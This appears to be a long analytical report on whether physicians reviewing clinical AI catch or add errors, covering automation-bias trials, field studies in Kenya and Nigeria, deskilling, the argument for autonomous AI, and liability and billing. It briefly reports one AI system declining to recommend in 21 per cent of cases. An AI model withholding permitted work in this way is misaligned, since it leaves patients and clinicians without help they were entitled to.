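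*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 test questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. With CORA's advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

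CORA plainly helped the physicians, but they did not improve on its overall accuracy. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those, about a third. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, they reached the wrong answer in 67, about a tenth. Accepting every answer from CORA would have scored 87.5 per cent, about five points more than the physicians achieved with its help.

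At those rates, review would correct more answers than it spoiled only if the tool was wrong in roughly a quarter of cases or more. These physicians probably spoiled answers at a higher rate than they would in ordinary clinical review, because they had already committed to their own answers. A doctor reading a finished draft has less reason to disagree with it, and so should spoil fewer outputs but also catch fewer errors.

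### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led one to reject it. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in the machine's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

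That result partly supports the AMA's insistence that a reviewer should be able to provide the same service without AI. More experienced readers were less likely to err when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced erred in more than half of those cases.

Physicians trained to evaluate AI output can still miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for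 the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the planted errors.

The trial had no group of physicians working without AI, so it cannot separate the harm from following bad advice from the benefit of receiving good advice. Both may have contributed to the gap between the two groups. Half of the recommendations contained errors, far more than any hospital would tolerate, though such frequent errors also gave physicians more reason to become suspicious.

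AMA policy calls for explanations of AI output, but two studies suggest that these do not reliably help physicians catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

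Citations had a similar effect in the CORA experiment. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians who saw no support in the cited sources kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported CORA kept theirs in 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign citations at random, and some of the questions in the second group may have been harder. But a busy reviewer would take a passage that appears to support the wrong answer as confirmation. The federal exemption for decision support relies on this kind of review, and these results suggest that it can also mislead physicians.

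Other experiments have found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. They replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial of AI-assisted lung pathology that found a loss of accuracy in only 32 observations, or 0.6 per cent.

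These percentages look reassuring partly because they include assessments where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In the lung trial, the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and it misled pathologists into adopting the wrong answer in 12, a tenth of those cases. That is still far better than the radiologists did, but the lung software was right almost 98 per cent of the time, whereas researchers had rigged the mammography suggestions. Physicians' automation bias evidently varies by task, so the rate in one task is a poor guide to the rate in another.

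### Physicians with AI against AI alone

The case for requiring physician review depends on whether AI performs better with a physician than without one, but most trials of physicians and AI test whether the tool helps the physician.

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, yet GPT-4 alone did much better than physicians with or without access to it. The same researchers ran a second trial in 2025 on decisions about managing patients. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did no better than GPT-4 alone.

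One possible explanation was that physicians did not know how to use a chatbot well. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 to address this. The physician and the AI each analysed the case, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued both analyses. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Some saw the AI's analysis first, and others answered before seeing it.

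| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 (management) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues (diagnosis) | 75% | 82% (AI second), 85% (AI first) | 87% to 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues (dermatology questions) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The paper by Everett and colleagues gives slightly different figures for AI alone in different places, which is why they are shown as a range. The differences between AI alone and physicians using it were not statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to detect only gaps of about ten points or more. The results are therefore consistent with either a small loss from adding a physician or no loss. The table shows no sign of the gain one would expect if review mainly caught errors.

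Everett and colleagues found that the AI reduced the number of very low scores. Averages can hide this change, which may matter more to patients than a few points on the average. The AI also made some physicians' answers worse. Among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

Pooling the trials doesn't settle much yet. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched four databases up to June 2025 and found ten eligible studies. Only two contributed to the combined score for diagnosis and management, which was about five points higher with AI. In a new setting, they would expect anything from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested AI alone, adding a clinician did not consistently help.

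Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are well behind the models physicians can use now. If newer models make fewer errors, the net benefit of review falls, unless reviewers have improved as well.

### Results from real clinics

A written case gives the physician the relevant facts in order, but in a clinic someone has to get them from a patient who may be feverish, forgetful or in a hurry. The best evidence from real care comes from Kenya and Nigeria, where most of the clinicians were not physicians and so would not count as qualified reviewers under the AMA's definition.

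Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then serve a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool checks the electronic record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers advice that the clinician can ignore. The clinician must read and acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing, but doesn't have to follow its advice. Although the AI reviews the clinician's work rather than the other way round, the clinician still makes the final decision.

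Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who read the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Among their patients, 3.8 per cent reported not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the other patients, a difference that could easily be chance. Several members of the research team worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model ran the tool.

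A randomised trial then measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The tool is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit but may have a small one. The network already audited its clinicians regularly, so it had less room for improvement than most clinics.

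Experts who read 2,000 records from the trial were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the clinician had used AI. A panel judged 92 per cent of 1,000 red-alert outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 and not at all in 23. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. Because the advice was usually sound, the main danger was that clinicians would fail to act on it, and automation bias could explain only a small part of the problem.

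*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found that community health workers in Nigeria were barely able to tell a language model's good advice from bad. The study covered 660 visits to two clinics in Kano. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from the model. A physician examined the same patient independently, provided the actual treatment and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient. Health workers followed about a third of them, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

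The same study casts doubt on the usual way of measuring review. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards rated the AI-assisted plans more highly, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model's advice also removed some needless malaria tests but added needless ones for urinary infection and anaemia.

A plan can look better on paper because it fits the notes, even when the notes leave out the patient's most important symptom. A physician who approves AI output from the record alone lacks the same information. This is true of both a remote doctor who signs renewals and a reviewer who later samples them. A treating physician who has examined the patient knows more, which may be a better argument for the AMA's "treating physician" condition than any of the trials with written cases.

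### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Physicians who use AI every day may also become less able to work without it (deskilling), and review depends on that ability. In the arithmetic above, if the share of errors that the physician fixed fell from 60 to 40 per cent, a tool with 50 errors per 1,000 cases would leave about 40 after review instead of 30.

The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced,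 with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

A fall of six points in three months would be alarming if AI had caused it, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an assessment for gastroenterologists, gives several reasons for caution. The study was observational, and the before and after groups differed in sex and in how often patients were sedated. The researchers adjusted for such differences but may not have accounted for them all. They did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure also hardly changed.

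Okumura and colleagues found no such decline in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies over three years at a single centre with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. When working without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, while weaker ones stayed about the same. Doctors who alternate between rooms with and without AI may keep their skills better than those who always have AI, but the study didn't test this directly.

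*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal that published the Japanese study, points to a different problem in the study's data. According to the letter, doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the procedures without AI, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than double the rate with AI. The letter suggests that the marks on the screen may draw doctors' attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The researchers did not randomise the patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways that matching missed. But if the letter is right, doctors can miss more dangerous growths while using AI even if they have lost none of their skill.

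The evidence for deskilling is weaker than its frequent citation suggests, though the risk is serious enough to plan for. In its August 2026 framework, the AMA says medical education should preserve the "independent clinical expertise" on which oversight depends, but it does not say how much unaided practice a physician would need.

### The argument for removing the physician

The *JAMA* opinion piece by Zeke Emanuel and three coauthors turns evidence of this kind into a case against routine human review. Its forecast of superior autonomous AI in some workflows by 2030 rests on three premises:

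1. AI already equals or beats physicians at cognitive tasks that range from gathering information to managing some chronic diseases.
2. When AI alone is better than humans alone at a task, it is also better than the two together.
3. AI will continue to improve, while physicians tend to override good advice and may lose their own skills.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several examples of AI performing well on cognitive tasks. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct final diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, whereas 20 internists did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302. Physician judges rated AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, above human doctors across 159 simulated consultations. In a trial of patients with type 2 diabetes, those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right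 dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days with standard care.

Some of the comparisons were unfair to the physicians. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that a Cedars-Sinai system gave optimal treatment recommendations in 77.1 per cent of 461 real cases, against 67.1 per cent for physicians. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. It covered mostly simple respiratory and urinary complaints in virtual urgent care, the AI declined to give a recommendation in 21 per cent of cases, and the judges knew which answers came from the AI.

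The claim that AI alone beats physicians working with AI relies on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding a human improved results when the human was the better performer and worsened them when the AI was. The claim also relies on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This finding is weaker than the claim, because the teams may have performed as well as AI alone.

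The pattern does not always hold. Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often they correct the AI's errors and how often they override its correct answers. A physician who is worse than the AI on average can still improve the result by recognising the cases in which the AI fails. Emanuel described the opposite possibility, that review adds errors, to Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, using the example of an AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Under the illustrative rates used earlier, a reviewer would turn its one error per 1,000 cases into about ten. But that calculation assumes the reviewer overrides one correct answer in 100. A reviewer who caught errors at the same rate but overrode only one correct answer in 10,000 would leave fewer errors than the AI made.

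The two human weaknesses the authors describe also affect review in opposite ways. They say that physicians distrust algorithms, a tendency found in about 75 per cent of studies on the subject, and that physicians are losing skills by relying on AI. A distrustful physician overrides the AI too often and adds errors, which makes care worse than it would be with the AI alone. A deskilled physician who accepts everything neither adds errors nor catches them, so supervised AI performs just like autonomous AI but costs more.

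The authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, that a few recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better, and that language models remain unpredictable in adversarial tests. Two of them have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check their selection of studies, but it does not affect whether the arithmetic is right.

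The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, also told Owens that "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop". This remark hardly addresses a prediction about 2030, and it includes no evidence on how many errors physicians catch or add.

A better reply, found in the AMA's framework, is that physicians must make decisions that fit each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Trials usually score answers against an expert's list. If a doctor rejects the recommended drug because the patient can't afford it, a trial may count the change as an error, even though the patient is better off. Some of the Kenyan clinicians' "unjustified" responses to red alerts may have had similar reasons that weren't recorded. Nobody knows how many did, and doctors can also be wrong to override an alert.

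Others criticised the quality of the evidence. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the case for AI over doctors "remains unproven", since the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, argued that doing better on measurable steps, such as choosing tests, doesn't necessarily produce healthier patients. He cited the Kenyan trial, in which records improved but treatment failures did not fall. This is a sound objection to treating test scores as proof of better care. It is less useful as a defence of keeping physicians in the loop, because the Kenyan trial tested clinicians with AI, not AI alone, and Emanuel could reply that the clinicians failed to act on the AI's good advice.

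Studies have begun to bring real patient data into the comparison, but they have not yet settled it. Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess who also worked on the trial by Everett and colleagues, told Narang (2026) that a study using real emergency cases had shown that the models' diagnostic performance was not just a product of artificial test cases. He added that this did not mean deploying a model would make a difference to patients. A fair test of the *JAMA* claim would randomise real patients to AI with or without review, in a low-risk task, and count harms in both groups. Until someone runs such a trial, the claims that review worsens care and that it makes care safer are both plausible extrapolations.

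### Ways to make review work better

Results so far are mixed on whether reviewers do better when they form an opinion before seeing the AI's, a step that should protect them from being led by it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first, and scored about nine points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. Physicians in the CORA experiment also answered first, and many still abandoned correct answers.

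The physician's opinion may also influence the AI's. In a sample of cases from the Everett trial, the AI's supposedly separate analysis repeated all of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. Because an analysis that repeats the physician's diagnoses can't check them, developers could have the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's. Independent reading also requires the physician to do all of the work that the tool was supposed to save. However, it leaves a record of what the physician thought beforehand, so a hospital could count how often the AI led physicians to change a right answer to a wrong one.

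*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tests a version of Google's AMIE that questions patients by text and prepares their cases, but must leave individual medical advice to a primary care physician who reviews each case later. In randomised simulated consultations, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians worked under the same restriction. AMIE followed the restriction accurately, and the overseeing physicians strongly preferred its work.

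The AMA asks for something close to prior approval of each decision, and the study suggests that this can work without the physician being present throughout the conversation. But the fact that physicians prefer one draft to another doesn't show that they would notice a serious error in the one they prefer. Better-written drafts might even be harder to reject. The human comparison groups were also at a disadvantage, because clinicians are used to giving advice during a consultation.

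Selective referral would send the physician only the cases most likely to contain an error. Suppose the tool that errs in ten of 1,000 cases can flag 100 doubtful ones, which include eight of the ten errors. The same physician, fixing 60 per cent of errors and spoiling 1 per cent of correct outputs, would fix about five errors and add one. That would leave about six errors, compared with ten without review and 14 if the physician reviewed everything. It would also cut the physician's work by nine-tenths. If the flags were no better than chance, however, the 100 cases would contain only about one error, and review would add slightly more errors than it fixed.

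The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial that directed physicians' attention while leaving every case with them. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers produced the ratings by averaging the judgements of three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, although the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9.

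That is a promising result for an inexpensive measure, but planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than the mistakes a model makes by itself. If all the models learned the same wrong fact, they would approve a wrong answer based on it. While developing AI Consult, Penda found that clinicians might begin to ignore alerts if it set the threshold for flagging a problem too low. A referral system would also need spot checks of the cases it did not flag, to find what it was missing.

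Caseload limits have the least supporting evidence, although they address the most obvious fault of mass approval. *Stuck on Suggestions* compared experts with and without time pressure. They gave up about 7 per cent of their correct judgements in both conditions, but their errors were larger under time pressure. The experiment provides little evidence about fatigue at the end of a long list, which a daily limit would mainly be meant to prevent.

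The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each case with AI. At that pace, a physician could review about 45 cases in an eight-hour day without a break. Renewing a familiar prescription should take much less time than diagnosing a difficult case, so no single daily limit would suit every task. A hospital could set its own limit by adding a few known errors to the review queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients, and finding when in the day physicians begin to miss them.

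## Liability and payment as means of control

No law requires a hospital to test reviewers it suspects of missing errors, but financial pressure might lead it to do so. A court can order a doctor, hospital or developer to pay for harm that AI helped to cause, and insurers decide which uses of AI they will pay clinics for. The AMA wants legislators to change who pays for harm. It already has some influence over insurers' payments because it owns the billing codes.

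### One missed cancer

Suppose a man's chest X-ray shows a small lung cancer. The hospital's software analyses the image, a radiologist reports it as normal, and 18 months later the cancer has spread. To win a negligence case, the man must prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the level a reasonably competent clinician would give) and thereby caused his injury. A wrong answer from the software is not enough by itself to prove any of these.

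If a radiologist agreed with software that had missed a cancer, the court would ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. The software's miss would be a weak defence, because the radiologist's job was to read the image. Reliance is harder to judge when a doctor can't check the tool's work, as with a risk score that combines 200 measurements. The dispute would then be over whether the doctor had good reason to trust the score for that kind of patient.

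Now suppose the software circled the cancer and the radiologist took it for a blood vessel. Disagreeing with software is not in itself negligent, and a radiologist who followed up every false mark would send many healthy people for needless scans. But the circle stays in the record, and the man's lawyer will show it to the jury. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raises the possibility that the standard of care will come to include AI, which would make an ignored warning harder to defend.

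In 2019 the law professor W. Nicholson Price and colleagues argued in *JAMA* that the law favoured doctors who kept to standard care whatever the software recommended, which made AI most attractive as a way to confirm decisions. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that they also advised doctors to learn when to apply an algorithm and how far to trust it. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a later brief in *JAMA Health Forum* that calls the doctor's position "no-win", because doctors must rely on opaque tools and still answer fully for the results. Their position under legal doctrine is better than that, since a doctor can be wrong about the AI without being negligent.

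The hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and in many states it also has its own duty to choose and maintain equipment with care. Perhaps its radiologists had complained about false marks, and an analyst raised the threshold without checking how many cancers the software would then miss. The man's lawyer could build a case on that decision alone. The Joint Commission's guidance on AI is voluntary, but the lawyer could still offer it as evidence of what a careful hospital does. A doctor could also cite the guidance to argue that testing was the hospital's job, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a viewpoint in *JAMA*. Lawyers and doctors could therefore use the guidance against hospitals that can't follow it, which probably include many of the independent hospitals that don't test their tools.

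The man would probably claim that the developer's product had a defective design or inadequate warnings. He might show that the company had trained the software on too few X-rays of people with curved spines like his, and that a feasible change would have fixed the problem. But courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In most states, the maker of a medical product also has to warn only the doctor, who is supposed to tell the patient what matters (the "learned intermediary" doctrine). A manual that clearly states the risks can therefore defeat a claim about warnings, even if the patient never saw it. Federal law blocks many claims against devices that have been through the FDA's most demanding review, but few AI devices have.

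Any of these claims can still fail on causation. If prompt treatment would have given the man a 60 per cent chance of survival, he can argue that he would probably have lived. If his chance would have been 45 per cent, he can't make that argument, and in some states he would get nothing, no matter how careless everyone had been. Other states would award part of the damages for the lost chance.

### What courts have decided

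No American court appears to have settled how these rules apply to a doctor who followed or rejected the advice of a modern AI model. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that they had found just 51 lawsuits over physical injuries involving software of any kind. Most concerned software much simpler than today's AI.

The Alabama Supreme Court decided one of the closest cases, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, in 2023. A family had sued over a death that followed screening with a tool for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The AMA says doctors should have this authority.

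Some claims against developers do go forward. In 2022 a federal appeals court revived a claim against Cerner, a maker of electronic records, over a patient who suffered brain damage after surgery. The doctor had ordered continuous oxygen monitoring, and the patient's side blamed the design of the ordering screen for the failure to start it in time. Outside medicine, a federal judge in Florida in 2025 allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a companion chatbot, over a teenager's suicide, and the parties later settled. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The Alabama case shows that a contract can still hinder such claims when a doctor is the intermediary between the system and the patient.

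### How jurors judge a doctor who overrides AI

Because there have been so few verdicts, experiments on mock jurors are the best evidence of what a lawyer would expect at trial. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave 1,334 US adults a short account of a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The accounts differed in what the AI had found. The table shows the share of participants who thought the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care.

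| What the account described | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it and the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist had little protection when the AI made the same mistake, and fared considerably worse when the AI was right. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms helped the radiologist, at least in the brain bleed case. A developer's published error rates could therefore affect a doctor's defence as well as a hospital's decision to buy the tool.

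Whether radiologists read a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people judge liability. In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, the AI again flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed. About 75 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already on the screen, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Clinical trials have so far found little gain in accuracy from having doctors answer first, so fear of lawsuits may push hospitals towards a slower routine that helps them defend claims more than it helps patients.

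An earlier experiment was more encouraging for doctors who follow AI. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting its advice protected the doctor. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not offer similar protection. Participants seem to have regarded following the AI as reasonable in itself, and to have given standard care less weight than lawyers would expect.

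All of these participants read a few paragraphs alone and online, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, and most injured patients don't sue. A study of New York hospital records from 1984 found that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. Lawsuits are therefore a poor way to detect careless review, though the fear of being sued may change how doctors work.

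### The AMA's division of responsibility

The AMA's liability framework, published on 29 October 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*), assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA mainly argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

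*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Indemnification is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses. If a hospital has agreed to indemnify a developer and a patient wins $1 million from the developer, the hospital may have to pay it. An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026), a website for physicians' writing, criticises AI companies whose terms put all the risk from a model's mistakes onto the clinician's licence. It argues that such blanket disclaimers were tolerable for software that scheduled appointments but not for software that writes suicide risk assessments.

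In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Whoever required the use of a product would be liable for its harmful errors, as in the AMA's 2019 policy. This call for new laws goes further than the AMA's 2023 position that physicians' liability should be limited but also follow "current legal approaches to medical liability" (quoted by HIT Consultant, 2023).

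The AMA has also told physicians that the responsibility is theirs. Its representative Shannon Curtis said at a panel that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", Medical Economics reported. In *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely*, the AMA warns physicians that they can be liable for clinical decisions informed by AI. A separate report on the subject from the AMA's Center for Digital Health and AI, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, treats physicians' responsibility and accountability for patient care as fundamental questions about the future of medicine.

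### Whether doctors can have direction without blame

One objection is that the AMA wants doctors to have authority over AI without the liability. A developer could copy the AMA's phrase "at the direction of the treating physician" into its licence and rely on it in court, much as the developer in Alabama relied on its own agreement.

The AMA can answer that physicians can direct a tool without controlling everything about it. Bettelheim reports the AMA's example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the physician cannot verify the inputs. It would be unfair to blame the physician for that. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that it was misguided to place all the liability for an algorithm's output on the end user, who often did not build, buy or install it.

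Under a similar principle in economics, the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. For the missed cancer, that is the radiologist if the cancer was plain to see, the hospital if its analyst had raised the threshold, and the developer if the software did badly on curved spines. Dividing responsibility this way follows from what each party controls and involves no contradiction.

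The proposed shield is harder to defend because its effect depends on what "as intended" covers. The instructions might tell radiologists to read every X-ray themselves and treat the software as a second opinion. A radiologist who glances at the picture for two seconds, sees no circle and signs would then not have used the product as intended, so the shield would not apply. A shield limited to doctors who reviewed the output with reasonable care would protect people whom negligence law already excuses. Extending it to careless doctors would remove a reason to do the review that the AMA says patients need.

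A narrow liability shield would still have some value, because even a doctor who wins a lawsuit may spend years on it. Bernstein's participants also judged radiologists harshly for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right. A law that ended weak claims early would spare careful doctors a long lawsuit. However, developers write the instructions for use, so they would largely decide which doctors qualified. A developer that demanded independent verification of every input would leave almost no doctor protected.

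In its framework, the AMA also holds that human oversight can't make up for inadequate system design or missing evidence, according to Yesil (2026), in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*. That is a good reason not to rely on doctors to compensate for bad products. But the claim is awkward because it implies that review is valuable mainly for good tools, which leave the fewest errors to catch.

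None of these divisions works without records of how the software was used. Yesil, who runs a health AI company, points out that many clinical AI tools query patients' records through a shared account, which hides who made each query. If the hospital can't show what the software read and which clinician acted on it, a court may be unable to tell an algorithm's error from a doctor's.

### Developers, insurers and patients

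Some members of Congress would give the protection to developers instead. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many lawsuits when a licensed professional uses their AI, provided they publish specified information about how it works and where it fails. The professional would remain responsible for the advice. The AMA wants much the same disclosure from developers but would shield physicians. By contrast, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law.

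Developers can fairly argue that they don't control how a hospital sets up their software or whether its doctors read the output. According to Bettelheim, hospitals tend to reply that many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws they can't easily identify, and they generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has asked the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that don't account for a product's actual risk. A problem may go unnoticed until a patient sues if hospitals can't see flaws and developers resist monitoring.

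Liability insurers could in effect regulate medical AI, because a company that must carry insurance has to satisfy an insurer. The insurer may ask for test results before it sets a price, and may charge more for a tool that acts without review. Compulsory cover would also help patients with claims against a start-up that has no money. But insurers may not want to cover these tools. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. If such exclusions spread, the AMA's insurance requirement could keep small developers out of medicine.

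The danger for patients is that everyone avoids blame. The man with lung cancer might find that a statute protects his radiologist and a contract protects the developer, while the hospital says it followed the vendor's instructions. Even with a good claim against the developer, he would need experts on both machine learning and radiology, and access to the company's test data. Public Citizen, which has long opposed limits on malpractice suits, demands that every AI prescription remain attributable to a licensed clinician. That would at least leave the patient with someone to hold responsible.

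The European Union's revised product liability directive, which expressly covers software and AI, will strengthen patients' claims against developers for products sold from 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company can't contract out of its liability to the injured person. The directive doesn't shield physicians, because it leaves claims against careless doctors to national law.

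### How a billing code affects a clinic's choice

Payment affects whether a clinic buys a medical AI tool, while a lawsuit comes only after harm. The AMA has influence over payment because it owns the copyright in CPT, the code set that federal rules require clinicians to use when they bill insurers electronically for most services. It also earns more from royalties, mostly on CPT, than from members' dues.

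The AMA's panel first decides whether a service gets a code. New technology often starts with a temporary code, which lets insurers track its use but does not guarantee payment. A permanent code normally requires evidence that the service works, that clinicians use it widely and that any device involved has FDA permission. Medicare then sets a rate, usually after advice from another AMA committee made up mostly of physicians. Many private insurers use Medicare's rates as a reference.

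For a doctor's office, Medicare calculates the payment roughly as follows, with adjustments for local costs:

*payment = (units for the clinician's work + units for practice expenses + units for malpractice insurance) × dollars per unit.*

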